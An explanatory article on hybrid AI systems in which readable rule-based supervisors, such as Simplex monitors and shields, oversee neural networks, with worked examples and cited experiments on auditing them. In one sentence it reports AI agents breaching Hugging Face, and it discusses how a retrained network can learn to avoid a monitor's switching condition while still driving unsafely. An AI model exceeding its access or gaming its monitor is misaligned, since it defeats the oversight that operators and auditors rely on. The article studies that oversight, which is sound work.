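# Neural networks under rule-based supervisors: can interpretable controllers make AI systems auditable?

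## What are these hybrids, and what does it mean to audit one?

A hybrid is an AI system in which a black box and an interpretable model jointly determine the output. A black box is a neural network, or another model whose computation is too large or tangled for a person to follow. An interpretable model, such as a rule list, a small decision tree, a regression with few terms or a short hand-written program, is simple enough for a person to follow from input to output. If the interpretable model overrides, filters, routes or directs the black box, it is the hybrid's supervisor.

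Developers combine neural networks with short rules because networks can handle messy inputs, such as camera images and free text, that short rules can't, while people can inspect the rules but not the networks. The hope is that an outsider could establish what the whole system does by reading the rules that govern it. Whether that works depends on where the rules are in the system and what the outsider wants to establish.

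### Models that a person can read

Angelino, Larus-Stone and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data*, give a rule list that predicts whether a defendant will reoffend within two years. Their algorithm found it in records from Broward County, Florida. It has three rules and a default:

1. A man aged 18 to 20: yes.
2. Otherwise, a person aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences: yes.
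3. Otherwise, a person with more than three prior offences: yes.
4. Everyone else: no.

The first line that fits a case determines the answer. A 22-year-old with one prior offence matches no line and gets the default answer, "no", but with one more prior offence the answer would be "yes". A reader can also see that the list treats 19-year-old men and women with the same clean record differently, which a court might well want to know. According to Angelino and colleagues, lists of this kind are close in accuracy to COMPAS, a commercial risk tool whose workings outsiders cannot inspect.

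A decision tree is a series of questions in which each answer determines the next question. One example in the American Mathematical Society's *How to Grow and Prune a Classification Tree* uses two questions to identify the species of an iris. If the petal is at most 2.45 cm long, the tree classifies the flower as a setosa. If the petal is longer, the tree classifies the flower as a versicolor when the petal is at most 1.75 cm wide, and as a virginica otherwise. This tree misclassifies 4% of the 150 flowers in the data. Statisticians built another small tree from 19 variables recorded for 215 heart-attack patients. Its three questions, about blood pressure, age and a fast heart rhythm, identified patients at risk of dying within 30 days more accurately than any other test then known.

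A linear regression is a weighted sum. One such formula, fitted to measurements of 498 healthy adults, estimates how many kilocalories a man's body uses a day at rest: 10 × weight in kilograms + 6.25 × height in centimetres − 5 × age in years + 5. For a man of 40 who weighs 80 kg and is 180 cm tall, the estimate is 800 + 1,125 − 200 + 5 = 1,730. Each number in the formula can be interpreted on its own. For example, another kilogram adds 10 kilocalories to the estimate, whatever the man's height or age.

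A neural network also consists of arithmetic. It multiplies the inputs by weights, adds up the products, passes each sum through a simple curve and feeds the results to the next layer, which does the same. But a modest network with 100 inputs and two inner layers of 1,000 units has over a million weights, and hardly any of them corresponds to a condition that a person could state. Someone could work out the output by hand and still not know why the network gave it. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues, 2024) cites a result by Barceló and colleagues that a computer can answer queries about why a model gave its output in a time that grows manageably with the model's size for decision trees, but not for multi-layer networks.

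Boosted tree ensembles, like neural networks, are black boxes. Each of many small trees contributes a number, and the prediction is the total. Anyone can read a single tree, but *Learning Auditable Classifier Models* (2026) points out that the ensemble's logic may run to thousands of conditions, and no self-contained rule accounts for a given prediction.

### Five places for the readable part

In an overriding design, the network normally has control, and the supervisor takes it away when a condition is met. For example, a neural network might drive a delivery van while a ten-line program applies the brakes whenever an obstacle is closer than 40 metres. The condition is a predicate, a yes-or-no test on the state of the van and its surroundings. In the Simplex design, the classic version, a simple, verified second controller takes over from the network.

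A filter checks single actions and leaves everything else to the network. For example, if an office assistant built on a language model proposed to delete a shared folder, a rule against deleting shared files would block that step. *NEXUS* (2026) describes such a monitor for language-model agents that operate software tools. The monitor receives the agent's plan as an ordered list of tool calls, with permissions and a mark on every irreversible step, and it can block the plan or require a revision. Each intervention traces back to a named rule, and an operator can change one rule without retraining anything. The monitor is itself a small hybrid, because it combines its rules with a learned risk score that allows graded responses.

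Routing designs divide the cases. A bank could approve or refuse the clear loan applications by rule and pass the rest to a network; passing a case on is called deferral. Ferry, Laberge and Aïvodji (2023), in *Learning Hybrid Interpretable Models*, define such a system by a simple model h_s, a complex model h_c and a region Ω of possible inputs. For an input x the output is

h_s(x) if x lies in Ω, and h_c(x) otherwise.

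Coverage, which several papers call transparency, is the share of cases that fall in Ω. At a coverage of 1 the system is an ordinary interpretable model, and at 0 it is a pure black box.

The readable part can also replace the network. Engineers might train a network in simulation to run a building's heating, fit a small decision tree to the network's outputs, and install only the tree. Kohler and colleagues do this for video games and simulated robots, and convert the trees into short Python programs that an expert can edit. Such a system is a hybrid only in how it was made. The network does not affect any output once the tree is running, so an auditor can read the whole controller by reading the tree.

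Finally, a readable program can call the network as a subroutine. Fraud checks on card payments commonly work like this. A learned model gives each transaction a risk score, and written rules combine the score with other facts to approve the payment, block it or send it to a person for review. The rules make the final decision, but nobody can trace how the model produced the score. *Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty* (2026) describes this mixture of score and rules as the most common architecture for risk decisions in production.

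### Explanations after the fact

Much research on opaque models instead leaves the model unchanged and explains its output afterwards. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, calls these methods post-hoc. They include heat maps of the pixels that most influence an image classifier, sentences from a second model trained on human commentary, and a small linear model fitted around a single case. These methods are attractive because they don't reduce predictive performance, but they also play no part in the decision, unlike a supervisor, whose removal would change some outputs.

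That difference matters because a post-hoc account can be wrong without any visible sign of error. Lipton notes that moving one pixel may produce a very different heat map, and that a model trained to imitate human players' commentary may not describe how the program chose its moves. Ferry and colleagues cite work in which people with bad intentions could manipulate such explanations. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin has argued on similar grounds that high-stakes decisions call for models that are interpretable from the outset.

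The same rule set can be used to make decisions or to explain a network's decisions. *NeuroRule* (2026) evolves rules to emulate a neural network and reports that the rules may even generalise better than the network, especially on data unlike the training data. If a bank replaces its network with those rules, the worst consequence of any difference between them is a poorer decision. If the bank keeps the network and shows customers the rules as an explanation, every customer whose case gets a different result from the rules than from the network receives a false explanation.

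### What an auditor can examine

In an audit, someone other than the builder uses evidence from a system's design, records or tests to check whether it meets a stated requirement. Verma, Padh and Thelisson (2025), in *Can AI be Auditable?*, similarly call for a systematic, independent and evidence-based evaluation, typically against standards set beforehand. They also count audits by a company's own staff, but report that outsiders have little trust in these, partly because companies rarely publish the results. They distinguish auditability from transparency and explainability. Good logs, documentation and access can make a system auditable even if nobody can explain its model. On that view, a readable supervisor helps an audit but is neither necessary nor sufficient for one.

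In practice, the rule-based supervisor may be the only part that outsiders see, because a company can disclose its rules without disclosing the network. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) reports that AI firms hesitate to give auditors access to their models, even as incidents such as the breach of Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents increase the demand for independent oversight.

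The requirement has to be precise enough to check, such as "No prediction changes when only the recorded sex changes," which the Florida rule list violates in its first line. "The system is fair" is too vague for an auditor to check. A precise statement of what a system must or must not do is called a specification.

An auditor may check the supervisor's logic, a single past decision or the whole system's behaviour against a specification. The auditor can check the logic by reading the rules, but needs a record to check a past decision. In the fraud example, *Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty* would have the log hold the score, the threshold, the path through the rules and the circumstances behind the threshold. An investigator can then show that the bank blocked a payment because its score of 0.91 exceeded the limit of 0.85 for foreign purchases, but not why the model produced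 that score.

An auditor needs evidence about the whole system to judge how it behaves. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (Davis, Martin and Moon, 2026) takes this principle from aerospace certification, where system-level faults require system-level tests. It gives the example of the Boeing 737 MAX, two of which crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. Among the main causes were control software that Boeing integrated without adequate review and pilots' lack of training to counter its errors. AI evaluation mostly focuses on components. By a count the paper cites, 57.3% of measures for responsible AI target the model and 3% target the full system.

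A small hybrid is enough to show how the supervisor's logic can pass an audit that the system fails. Jabbar Zare, Aïvodji and colleagues (2026), in *When Interpretability Is Unequally Distributed*, reproduce a predictor of reoffending that consists of three rules and a random forest, a black box made of many decision trees whose outputs it pools. The rules predict:

- no reoffending for people of 30 or over without prior crimes;
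- reoffending for people aged 24 to 30 with more than five;
- no reoffending for people of 30 or over with one to three.

All other cases go to the forest. Suppose the specification is that the system never predicts reoffending for a person without prior crimes. The supervisor satisfies this, because its only rule that predicts reoffending applies to people with more than five prior crimes. But no rule covers anyone under 24, so the forest makes the prediction for a 22-year-old man with no prior crimes. If it predicts that he will reoffend, the system violates the specification even though every rule satisfies it.

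The rules also show how to fix this. If the builders add a rule at the top, "if there are no prior crimes, predict no reoffending", the property holds for the whole system whatever the forest contains, provided the records of prior crimes are correct. A property of the supervisor carries over to the whole system when the supervisor makes the final decision on every case the specification covers. Other system-level properties can't be established from the rules alone. For example, Jabbar Zare and colleagues found that some demographic groups are sent to the black box far more often than others, and an auditor can measure that only with data on the people who pass through the system.

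Even a model with no black box in it can be accurate on its data and fail in use. Lipton describes a model that rated pneumonia patients with asthma as less likely to die than other pneumonia patients. This was true in the hospital records because doctors had treated the patients with asthma more aggressively. If a hospital had used the model to decide who needed urgent care, it would have withdrawn the treatment that made the prediction true. A doctor who can read the model might catch the error, but only if they know how hospitals treat these patients.

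### Readable and verifiable

Lipton's test for readability, which he calls simulatability, is whether a person can take the input and the model's parameters and, in reasonable time, work through every calculation that leads to the output. No family of models passes automatically, because an unwieldy rule list or a deep tree may be harder to follow than a compact neural network. Researchers therefore limit the size of their models. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) caps the depth of its decision trees, and Kohler and colleagues, who complain that an earlier method's trees had too many rules to count as interpretable, keep their own programs to between 16 and 64 nodes.

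Lipton distinguishes the size of a decision tree from the length of one calculation. A balanced tree with 4,096 endpoints takes 12 questions to reach any one of them, so a person can retrace a single decision in a minute even though nobody can survey the whole tree.

A computer can check a tree of that size through formal verification, which is a mathematical proof that a model of a system meets a specification for every input or state considered. Suppose the tree controls the van's speed, and the specification forbids the van to accelerate when an obstacle is closer than 40 metres. A program finds every endpoint that outputs "accelerate" and checks whether the answers on the path to it are compatible with a distance below 40 metres. If they never are, the tree satisfies the specification for every possible input, even though no person has understood the tree.

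Conversely, anyone can read the rule "brake when an obstacle is closer than 40 metres", but it is unsafe at motorway speed. A van that slows by 8 metres per second every second needs about 31 metres to stop from 80 km/h, but about 48 metres from 100 km/h. A reader cannot tell this from the rule alone. To prove that the van stops in time, an engineer needs a model of its speed, its brakes and the road surface, and the proof does not hold if the road is more slippery than the model assumes.

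## How does a simple controller take over from a neural network?

The delivery van that a ten-line program can brake is a simple case of the Simplex architecture, which combines two algorithms so that the system keeps the safety of one and gains the features of the other (Crenshaw, 2008). Engineers at Carnegie Mellon University developed Simplex in the 1990s for another purpose, to change a control system's software safely while the system was running (Seto, Krogh and colleagues, 1998, *Dynamic control system upgrade using the Simplex architecture*). Lui Sha set out the general idea in a 2001 article, *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*.

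*Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) illustrates the idea with sorting. Suppose a programmer has a slow sorting program with a proof of correctness and a fast one that nobody has managed to verify. The fast program runs first. It can rearrange the items but can't add, delete or alter any, and it has to finish before a timer runs out. A short routine then checks in one pass that the list is in order. If the list is out of order or late, the slow program sorts the items instead, so the output is correct whatever the fast program does.

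A steering command is harder to check than a sorted list, because there may be no test of whether it is right. But it is often possible to predict its effect on the system. Sha's rule is to reject a command if it might make the system unstable, and otherwise to accept it.

### The controllers and the monitor

A Simplex system has a learned controller, which performs well but has no proof of safety, and a fallback controller, which is simple and verified. A monitor decides which of them acts. The system repeats the same steps in every control period, which usually lasts a fraction of a second:

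1. Sensors measure the state of the system, such as its position and speed.
2. The learned controller proposes an action.
3. The monitor predicts the state at the end of the period if the system takes that action.
4. If the fallback controller could keep the system safe from the predicted state onwards, the action goes ahead. Otherwise the fallback controller takes over.

In the original Simplex design, the fallback controller stays in control until a person re-enables the other controller, whereas a filter replaces one action and then lets the network continue.

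The fallback controller can be very simple. On a wheeled robot, it might do nothing but brake. The Boeing 777 has a more capable one, based on the control laws of the older 747. Sha reports that the newer, more complex controller should keep the aircraft within the range of conditions the older laws can handle.

### Why the network cannot make the system unsafe

Phan, Grosu and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Simplex Architecture*, define the safe region precisely. Let f(s, a) be the state that follows one period after the system takes action a in state s. Let β(s) be the action that the fallback controller takes in state s, and let U be the set of unsafe states, such as those in which a car touches an obstacle. The recoverable set R is the largest set of states that meets two conditions:

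- no state in R belongs to U;
- if s is in R, then f(s, β(s)) is in R too.

A state can be safe without being recoverable. A car one metre from a wall and heading towards it at 20 m/s hasn't hit anything yet, but no brakes can stop it in time.

This definition implies that the monitor has to switch whenever f(s, a) lies outside R, where a is the action the network proposes. It may also switch in other cases, which reduces performance but not safety.

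The proof of safety is by induction. Suppose the system is in R at the start of a period. If the monitor lets the network's action through, the next state is in R, because otherwise the monitor would have switched to the fallback controller. If the fallback controller acts, the next state is in R by the second condition. A system that starts in R therefore stays in R, which contains no unsafe states.

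The proof assumes nothing about the network, which could be badly trained or output random numbers. But it does assume that f describes the real system, that the sensors report the true state, that the system starts in R, and that the simple software always works. To justify the last assumption, Sha says engineers have to verify that faults in the complex software can't corrupt the simple software, that the simple software runs on time, and that it functions correctly despite every fault they have assumed possible.

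The argument also extends to groups of machines, but this takes extra work because whether two robots collide depends on what both do, and neither robot's monitor controls the other. Mehmood, Stoller and colleagues (2020), in *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems*, therefore split each condition on a pair of robots into one half for each robot, so that the pair is safe if each meets its half. They prove that the group stays safe if it starts in a recoverable state and every member runs the same design. The proof doesn't cover groups in which any robot runs a different design, and it assumes that each robot senses its neighbours accurately.

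### A car and a stationary obstacle

Suppose a car drives at 20 m/s towards a stationary obstacle. It can brake at 5 m/s² and accelerate at up to 2 m/s², and its control period is 0.1 s. The fallback controller brakes as hard as it can. The car needs v²/(2 × 5) metres to stop from speed v, which is 40 m at 20 m/s. A state is recoverable if the gap to the obstacle is larger than this stopping distance.

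The monitor has to switch when the gap is below 42.81 m. Switching at 40 m would be too late, because the network might accelerate the car during the next 0.1 s period. At full acceleration, the car would cover 20 × 0.1 + ½ × 2 × 0.1² = 2.01 m in that time and reach 20.2 m/s. It would then need 20.2²/10 = 40.80 m to stop, for a total of 2.01 + 40.80 = 42.81 m.

If the gap is 45 m, the network stays in control for the next period, even if it accelerates as hard as it can. After one period of maximum acceleration, the gap is 42.99 m and the speed is 20.2 m/s. The monitor recalculates the threshold for the new speed and gets 43.65 m. The gap is now below the threshold, so the fallback controller brakes, and the car stops about 2.2 m from the obstacle.

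Like the van's braking rule, this monitor is easy to read but reliable only if the car can brake as hard as the rule assumes. On a wet road where it can brake at only 4 m/s², a car that starts to brake from 20 m/s at a gap of 42.8 m hits the obstacle at 7.6 m/s, or about 27 km/h. A log of the monitor's calculations would contain no error, because the monitor followed its rule exactly.

### Switching back and retraining

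A system that never returns control to the network loses the network's benefits after the first alarm. The Neural Simplex Architecture of Phan and colleagues adds a rule for switching back and retrains the network while the fallback controller has control.

Returning control to the network as soon as the system is recoverable might make it switch back and forth between controllers. Phan and colleagues propose two stricter tests. The monitor can simulate the network's behaviour for several periods and return control only if no new switch would occur, or it can wait until the system is far enough from the switching boundary. A poor choice of test can't make the system unsafe, because the monitor still checks every action after the network regains control.

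While the fallback controller acts, the network continues to propose actions, and a simulation calculates what each of them would have led to. An action that would have triggered a switch gets a large penalty, and any other action gets a reward for performance. The system retrains the network on these examples.

The network learns from its own rejected actions rather than from the fallback controller's replacements. Phan and colleagues compared the two methods on a simulated pendulum that must stay upright on a moving cart. When they replaced each unrecoverable action during training and taught the network only the replacement, the trained network proposed unrecoverable actions in all 1,000 test runs. It proposed none when they penalised it for its own unrecoverable actions. Both results held for two learning algorithms.

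The larger experiment simulates a rover that has to reach a target among 12 round obstacles. The rover has 32 distance sensors and a top speed of 0.8 m/s, from which it can stop in 0.2 m. A state at top speed is recoverable if the nearest obstacle is at least 0.41 m away, which covers the stopping distance, a safety distance of 0.2 m and an allowance of 0.01 m for gaps between the sensors. The fallback controller stops the rover, turns it to a safe heading and drives on. The network gets control back once every obstacle is at least 0.81 m away.

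In 10,000 runs from random starting points, the monitor switched to the fallback controller in 456. The fallback controller was in charge for 70,974 periods in total, or about 16 seconds on average in each of those runs, and the network was updated in every period. Phan and colleagues then tested the network without a monitor from 1,000 starting points. Retraining increased the number of runs that reached the target from 865 to 970 and reduced the number that met the switching condition from 100 to 8. Ordinary training for another three million steps brought much less improvement, with 879 runs reaching the target and 78 meeting the condition.

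These results are for the obstacle field the network trained on. Even there, the retrained network would need the monitor in 8 of 1,000 runs.

The second experiment simulates an artificial pancreas, a device that gives insulin automatically to people with type 1 diabetes. Too much insulin causes dangerously low blood sugar, and the device can't take insulin back, so the fallback controller turns off the pump. Phan and colleagues deliberately undertrained the network. The fallback controller took over in 250 of the first 400 runs and in none of the remaining 9,600. When they tested the networks alone, the original reached an unrecoverable state in all 1,000 runs and the retrained one in none.

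The average total reward rose from 824 to 2,402. A run ended when the network reached an unrecoverable state, so part of that increase comes from longer runs. The reward per step rose from about 3.8 to 4.8. The paper also reports only 61 updates to the network, although 250 runs involved retraining. These figures are hard to reconcile if each period under the fallback controller brings an update.

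A safety proof may cover only part of what a device should do. The artificial pancreas should keep blood sugar between 4 and 11 mmol/L, but the definition of a recoverable state covers only the lower limit. Turning off the pump doesn't correct high blood sugar, so the proof doesn't rule it out.

### Two physical systems from 2025

Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025), in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, built Simplex into a real pendulum and a real rover. Both systems use a hypervisor, software that divides one computer into isolated virtual machines. One virtual machine runs the network under ordinary Linux. The other performs the critical tasks of reading the safety sensors, running the monitor and the fallback controller, and sending commands to the motors. This separation addresses Sha's requirement that faults in the complex software can't corrupt the simple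 software.

The pendulum is a pole at the end of a horizontal arm, which a motor turns to keep the pole upright. The learned controller is a network with 769 parameters. The fallback controller multiplies the errors in two angles and two angular speeds by fixed numbers. Nesti and colleagues approximate the recoverable set with an ellipsoid, xᵀPx < 1, where x holds those four quantities and P is a fixed 4 × 4 matrix. The fallback controller takes over when xᵀPx, an index of instability, reaches 1 and returns control to the network when it falls below 0.1. The monitor also checks that the network's commands arrive on time.

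In one recorded run, a push disturbed the pendulum, and the network drove it towards instability. The monitor switched to the fallback controller, which steadied the pendulum, and the network then resumed control.

However, this monitor checks only the pendulum's current state, while the induction proof depends on checking the state to which the network's command would lead. Nesti and colleagues acknowledge that a single bad command could therefore carry the pendulum beyond recovery. They omitted the prediction because the computer had little time and memory to spare and because the ellipsoid was much smaller than the true recoverable set. They report that this failure never occurred in their experiments. They also varied the parameters of their model by 5% and found no unrecoverable state among the points they sampled on the ellipsoid's boundary. These tests are decent evidence that the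 pendulum is safe, but they do not prove it.

The rover drives along a corridor about 20 m long with two bends. Its network uses distances from a laser scanner to set the speed and rate of turn. The monitor uses only the laser distances and defines three zones around the rover. An obstacle in the outer zone limits the speed to 1.5 m/s, and one in the middle zone limits it to 1 m/s. An obstacle in the inner zone stops the rover until a person allows the network to resume. Nesti and colleagues set the limits by experiment because the wheels slipped on the corridor floor.

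They describe three kinds of run:

- In a normal run, the monitor never intervened. The network's top speed was 1 m/s, so the speed limits made no difference.
- When someone threw a cardboard box in front of the rover, the monitor ordered a stop within one sensing period of 0.1 s.
- In a simulated attack that doubled the network's speed commands, the monitor limited the speed in both bends and on part of the straight. The rover finished the course without a stop.

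Nesti and colleagues report neither the number of switches nor the speed of either machine without its monitor, so readers can't tell how much the design reduced performance. Caution does seem to have been a problem, though. They made the zones at the sides of the rover smaller than safety at top speed would require, because larger ones would have caused many false stops in a corridor two metres wide. They justify this by saying that the network's commands never exceed 1 m/s. But the simulated attack removes that limit, and the architecture is supposed to work without trusting the network.

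### The cost of caution

A monitor that always chose the fallback controller would be safe but would make the network useless. Ramakrishna, Harstell and colleagues (2019), in *Dynamic-Weighted Simplex Strategy for Learning Enabled Cyber Physical Systems*, see balancing safety against the network's usefulness as a key difficulty of Simplex. Engineers usually can't calculate the recoverable set exactly, so they use a smaller set that they can prove is recoverable. The monitor therefore switches unnecessarily when the system enters a state that is recoverable but outside the smaller set.

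Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture*, measured the cost for a simulated delivery robot that must stay within 1 m of its planned path. The fallback controller steers towards a point 1 m ahead and never exceeds 0.5 m/s. They ran 1,190,700 simulations of this controller to find the states from which it reliably returns to the path. In the worst case it needed 12.45 s to do so, and they therefore made the monitor wait that long before returning control to the network. On a track with right-angled corners the results were:

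| Controller | Average speed (m/s) | Largest distance from path (m) |
|---|---|---|
| Network alone | 0.730 | 1.375 |
| Fallback controller alone | 0.490 | 0.539 |
| Simplex with both | 0.492 | 0.708 |
| Regulated Pure Pursuit | 0.949 | 0.734 |

On this track, the network alone broke the 1 m limit. Simplex stayed within it but was hardly faster than the fallback controller, so the network added almost nothing. Regulated Pure Pursuit, a standard path-following method without a neural network, also stayed within the limit and was almost twice as fast. On a gently curving track, the monitor had little need to intervene, and Simplex was about as fast as the network alone (0.543 against 0.544 m/s).

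Jäger and colleagues also tested the cautious monitor with a deliberately undertrained network, which strayed up to 2.753 m from the path on its own. With Simplex, the largest distance was 0.936 m, which meets the requirement but exceeds the 0.681 m their analysis had given as the worst case. They attribute the difference to the track's sharp corners, which the simulated paths didn't cover.

Engineers can reduce unnecessary switches by calculating more precisely what could happen next. In the car example, the monitor switches at 42.81 m because it assumes full acceleration. If it instead checks the action the network proposes, a network holding a steady 20 m/s can stay in control until the gap is 42 m, and one already braking fully can stay in control for longer. Ramakrishna and colleagues cite a more general method, real-time reachability, which combines a recoverable set calculated in advance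 with calculations, made during operation, of the states the system could reach next. Nesti and colleagues point out that such calculations may need too much time and memory for a small real-time computer, and that they scale badly to systems with many variables.

A better fallback controller can have a similar effect. Mehmood and colleagues design theirs to move to safer states as quickly as possible, which reduces the margin the monitor needs. Jäger and colleagues' results also suggest this would help, since their fallback controller was slow to return to the path and to drive along it.

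Returning control to the neural network limits the performance lost in each intervention, but how much it helps depends on the waiting time. Phan and colleagues switch back as soon as a short simulation or a distance test allows it, while the delivery robot has to wait 12.45 s. At the fallback controller's top speed of 0.5 m/s, the robot covers about 6.2 m in that time, most of one of the track's shorter sides (7.5 m). Jäger and colleagues suggest limiting the average time between switches instead of each interval, but this would require stricter monitoring.

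Ramakrishna and colleagues propose blending the two controllers instead of switching between them. They are also concerned about abrupt changes, and cite work on pacemakers in which a jump from 65 to 120 beats per minute could make a patient dizzy. Their system's command is a weighted average:

command = w × network's command + (1 − w) × fallback controller's command.

A learning algorithm sets w according to the situation and adjusts the speed. On a model car, the network's weight settled at about 0.95 on straight stretches and 0.8 in bends. The car left the track 60% less often than with the network alone, and it drove faster.

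But the safety proof no longer holds with blending, because a mixture of a safe and an unsafe command can be unsafe. Suppose the car in the earlier example is 41 m from the obstacle at 20 m/s, the network's command is full acceleration and the fallback controller's is full braking. With equal weights, the car brakes at 1.5 m/s². After 0.1 s it is 39.01 m from the obstacle and needs 39.40 m to stop. Ramakrishna and colleagues therefore restrict the method to systems that can tolerate some violations. Their fallback controller wasn't reliably safe either, since it left the track more often than the network did at high speed.

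### What an auditor can learn from a switch

A useful record of a switch contains the time, the measured state, the network's proposed action, the monitor's threshold and the action the system took. For the car, it might show a speed of 20.2 m/s, a gap of 42.99 m, a threshold of 43.65 m and full braking. An auditor can repeat the calculation to confirm that the monitor followed its rule. The auditor can also judge whether the rule was too cautious, for example if the network had proposed to brake.

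As with the log in the fraud example, a reader can't tell from this record why the network proposed its action, or whether the gap was really 42.99 m. If a second neural network estimated the distance from a camera image, any error in the estimate would appear in the log as an ordinary measurement.

Missed switches are a more serious gap. If the log contains only the monitor's interventions, an auditor can find unnecessary ones but not the times when the monitor should have intervened and didn't. To find those times, the auditor needs the state and the proposed action in every period, which for the car means ten entries a second, and some independent evidence of what was around the car.

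The number of switches is also hard to interpret. It may fall because the network has improved, as in the rover experiment, but retraining penalises the network for meeting the switching condition, not for causing harm. If that condition uses the wrong braking figure, the network can learn to avoid meeting it and still drive in a way that the real brakes can't handle. Retraining also means that the network in service may no longer be the one the auditor tested. The induction proof still holds, but earlier tests of how well the network drives may be out of date.

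## How can rules remove unsafe actions before the network chooses?

A shield removes only the actions that could lead to a violation of the specification and lets the network choose among the rest, whereas a Simplex monitor takes control away from the network when its next action would be too risky. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) applies shields to reinforcement learning, in which a program called the agent learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. The shield works during training as well as afterwards, because trial and error is risky for a machine that can do damage.

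To build such a shield, engineers write a safety rule and a model of the agent's surroundings. An algorithm then uses both to calculate which actions are safe in each state.

### The rule, the model and the game

The rule is a formula in linear temporal logic, a notation for statements about sequences of events. G means "at every step" and X means "at the next step". Alshiekh and colleagues give the example of a hot-water tank that holds 100 litres. Once a second, the agent decides whether the inflow valve is open or closed. The tank must never run dry or overflow:

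G(level > 0) ∧ G(level < 100)

To limit wear, each valve setting also has to last at least three seconds:

G((open ∧ X close) → (XX close ∧ XXX close))

In words, if the valve is open now and closed a second later, it stays closed for the two seconds after that. A fourth clause is the same with "open" and "closed" swapped. These are all safety properties, meaning that any violation shows up after a finite number of steps. "The tank will be full one day" is not a safety property, because however long the tank has gone without filling, it could still fill later.

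The model, which Alshiekh and colleagues call an abstraction, needs to cover only what matters to the rule. For the tank, it specifies that 1 to 2 litres a second flow in while the valve is open and that 0 to 1 litres a second flow out. It leaves out the heater's energy use, which the agent has to learn.

The algorithm combines the rule and the model into a game between the controller and its environment. The controller chooses a valve setting, the environment responds with any flow the model allows, and the controller loses if the rule is ever broken. The tank's game has 602 states. Its solution is the winning region, the set of states from which the controller can obey the rule forever, whatever the environment does.

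The resulting shield doesn't let the valve open when the tank holds more than 93 litres. Once opened, the valve would have to stay open for three seconds, which could add 6 litres, so a tank with 94 litres could reach 100. The shield also keeps the valve open until the level reaches 4 litres, because three seconds of outflow could empty a tank that holds 3.

### Deleting the losing states

To find the winning region, the algorithm starts with the set W₀ of all states that don't themselves break the rule. It then deletes states in rounds:

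Wₖ₊₁ = {s in Wₖ : some action leads from s only to states in Wₖ}

The algorithm deletes states in rounds until it reaches a fixed point, where a round deletes nothing. The remaining set W is the winning region. An action may have several possible results, and the shield permits it if every state it could lead to is in W.

Suppose a vehicle has d free cells between it and a wall, and its speed s is 0, 1, 2 or 3. At each step it changes its speed by at most one, then advances one cell per unit of its new speed. It crashes if its new speed is greater than d.

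Round one deletes the states (d, s) = (0, 2), (0, 3) and (1, 3), where the vehicle hits the wall on the next step even if it brakes as hard as it can. For example, a vehicle in state (1, 3) can slow only to speed 2, which would move it two cells when only one is free. Round two deletes (2, 3), because slowing to speed 2 avoids the wall for one step but leads to (0, 2), which is already deleted. Round three deletes nothing. From (3, 3), for example, the vehicle can slow to 2, then 1, then 0, and stop right at the wall.

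The shield permits these speeds for the next step:

| Free cells | Speed now 0 | Speed now 1 | Speed now 2 | Speed now 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | deleted | deleted |
| 1 | 0, 1 | 0, 1 | 1 | deleted |
| 2 | 0, 1 | 0, 1 | 1 | deleted |
| 3 to 5 | 0, 1 | 0, 1, 2 | 1, 2 | 2 |
| 6 or more | 0, 1 | 0, 1, 2 | 1, 2, 3 | 2, 3 |

In state (2, 2), the vehicle could physically choose speed 1, 2 or 3. At speed 3 it hits the wall immediately, and speed 2 leads to the deleted state (0, 2), so the shield allows only speed 1.

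The proof of safety uses the same induction as for Simplex and also requires no assumptions about the network. The recoverable set in Simplex depends on one fallback controller, while W contains every state from which some controller could keep the vehicle safe. With the same model, a shield therefore never blocks an action that a Simplex monitor would allow.

An auditor who has the model can check a shield without recomputing it. The auditor only needs to go through the table once and confirm that every state in it obeys the rule and has at least one permitted action, and that permitted actions lead only to states in the table.

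### Offering safe actions or correcting unsafe ones

Alshiekh and colleagues describe two places for the shield. A preemptive shield gives the agent a list of safe actions, and the agent picks one. A post-posed shield lets the agent pick any action and replaces it only if it is unsafe. In state (3, 2), a preemptive shield would offer speeds 1 and 2. If the agent picked speed 3, a post-posed shield would replace it with speed 1 or 2. The agent can also rank several actions, and the shield then takes the highest-ranked safe one.

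A preemptive shield needs an agent that can choose from a changing list of actions. A post-posed shield also works with a network that has finished training and has no information about the shield. It is also more useful to an auditor because it can log every rejected action, which shows how often the network would have acted unsafely. A preemptive shield cannot produce this log because the network never makes an unsafe choice.

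If a post-posed shield operates during training, engineers can penalise the agent for a rejected action, as in the Neural Simplex Architecture, or credit the rejected action with the reward its replacement earned. With the second method, the agent may keep proposing unsafe actions, because the shield always replaces them with safe ones. With either method, the shield has to stay in place after training.

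Alshiekh and colleagues also prove that their shields interfere as little as possible. A shield blocks an action only if, after that action, a violation would be possible in some environment that fits the model and everything observed so far, whatever the agent did next.

### Violations and reward

The original experiments were all simulations, and the paper reports them mainly as reward curves. In one, a robot on a 9 × 9 grid had to visit coloured squares in order without hitting a wall or staying on a bomb for more than two steps. Computing the shield took two seconds. The shielded agent learned faster than the unshielded ones and never received a negative reward. An agent trained with large penalties for unsafe actions instead of a shield didn't reach the maximum reward.

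In another experiment, a neural network learned to drive a car around a block. Its reward rose, but it was still crashing at the end of the simulation. Adding a shield made it learn faster and prevented every crash. In the video game *Seaquest*, where a submarine must surface before its oxygen runs out, the shield prevented all violations and left the score about the same. The network received only images of the screen, but the shield read the oxygen level and depth directly from the simulator. A real submarine would need reliable sensors to measure these values.

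Brorholt, Høeg-Petersen and colleagues (2025), in *Uppaal Coshy*, report tests on a simulated ball that a player must keep bouncing and can hit every 0.1 seconds. An agent trained only to minimise hits never hit the ball, which came to rest in all 10,000 test runs of 120 seconds. An agent trained under a shield kept it bouncing in all 10,000, with an average of 34.6 hits per run. The comparison shows how many hits safety took here, but it doesn't show that a shield is better than penalties for letting the ball stop, because the unshielded agent had no reason to keep the ball moving.

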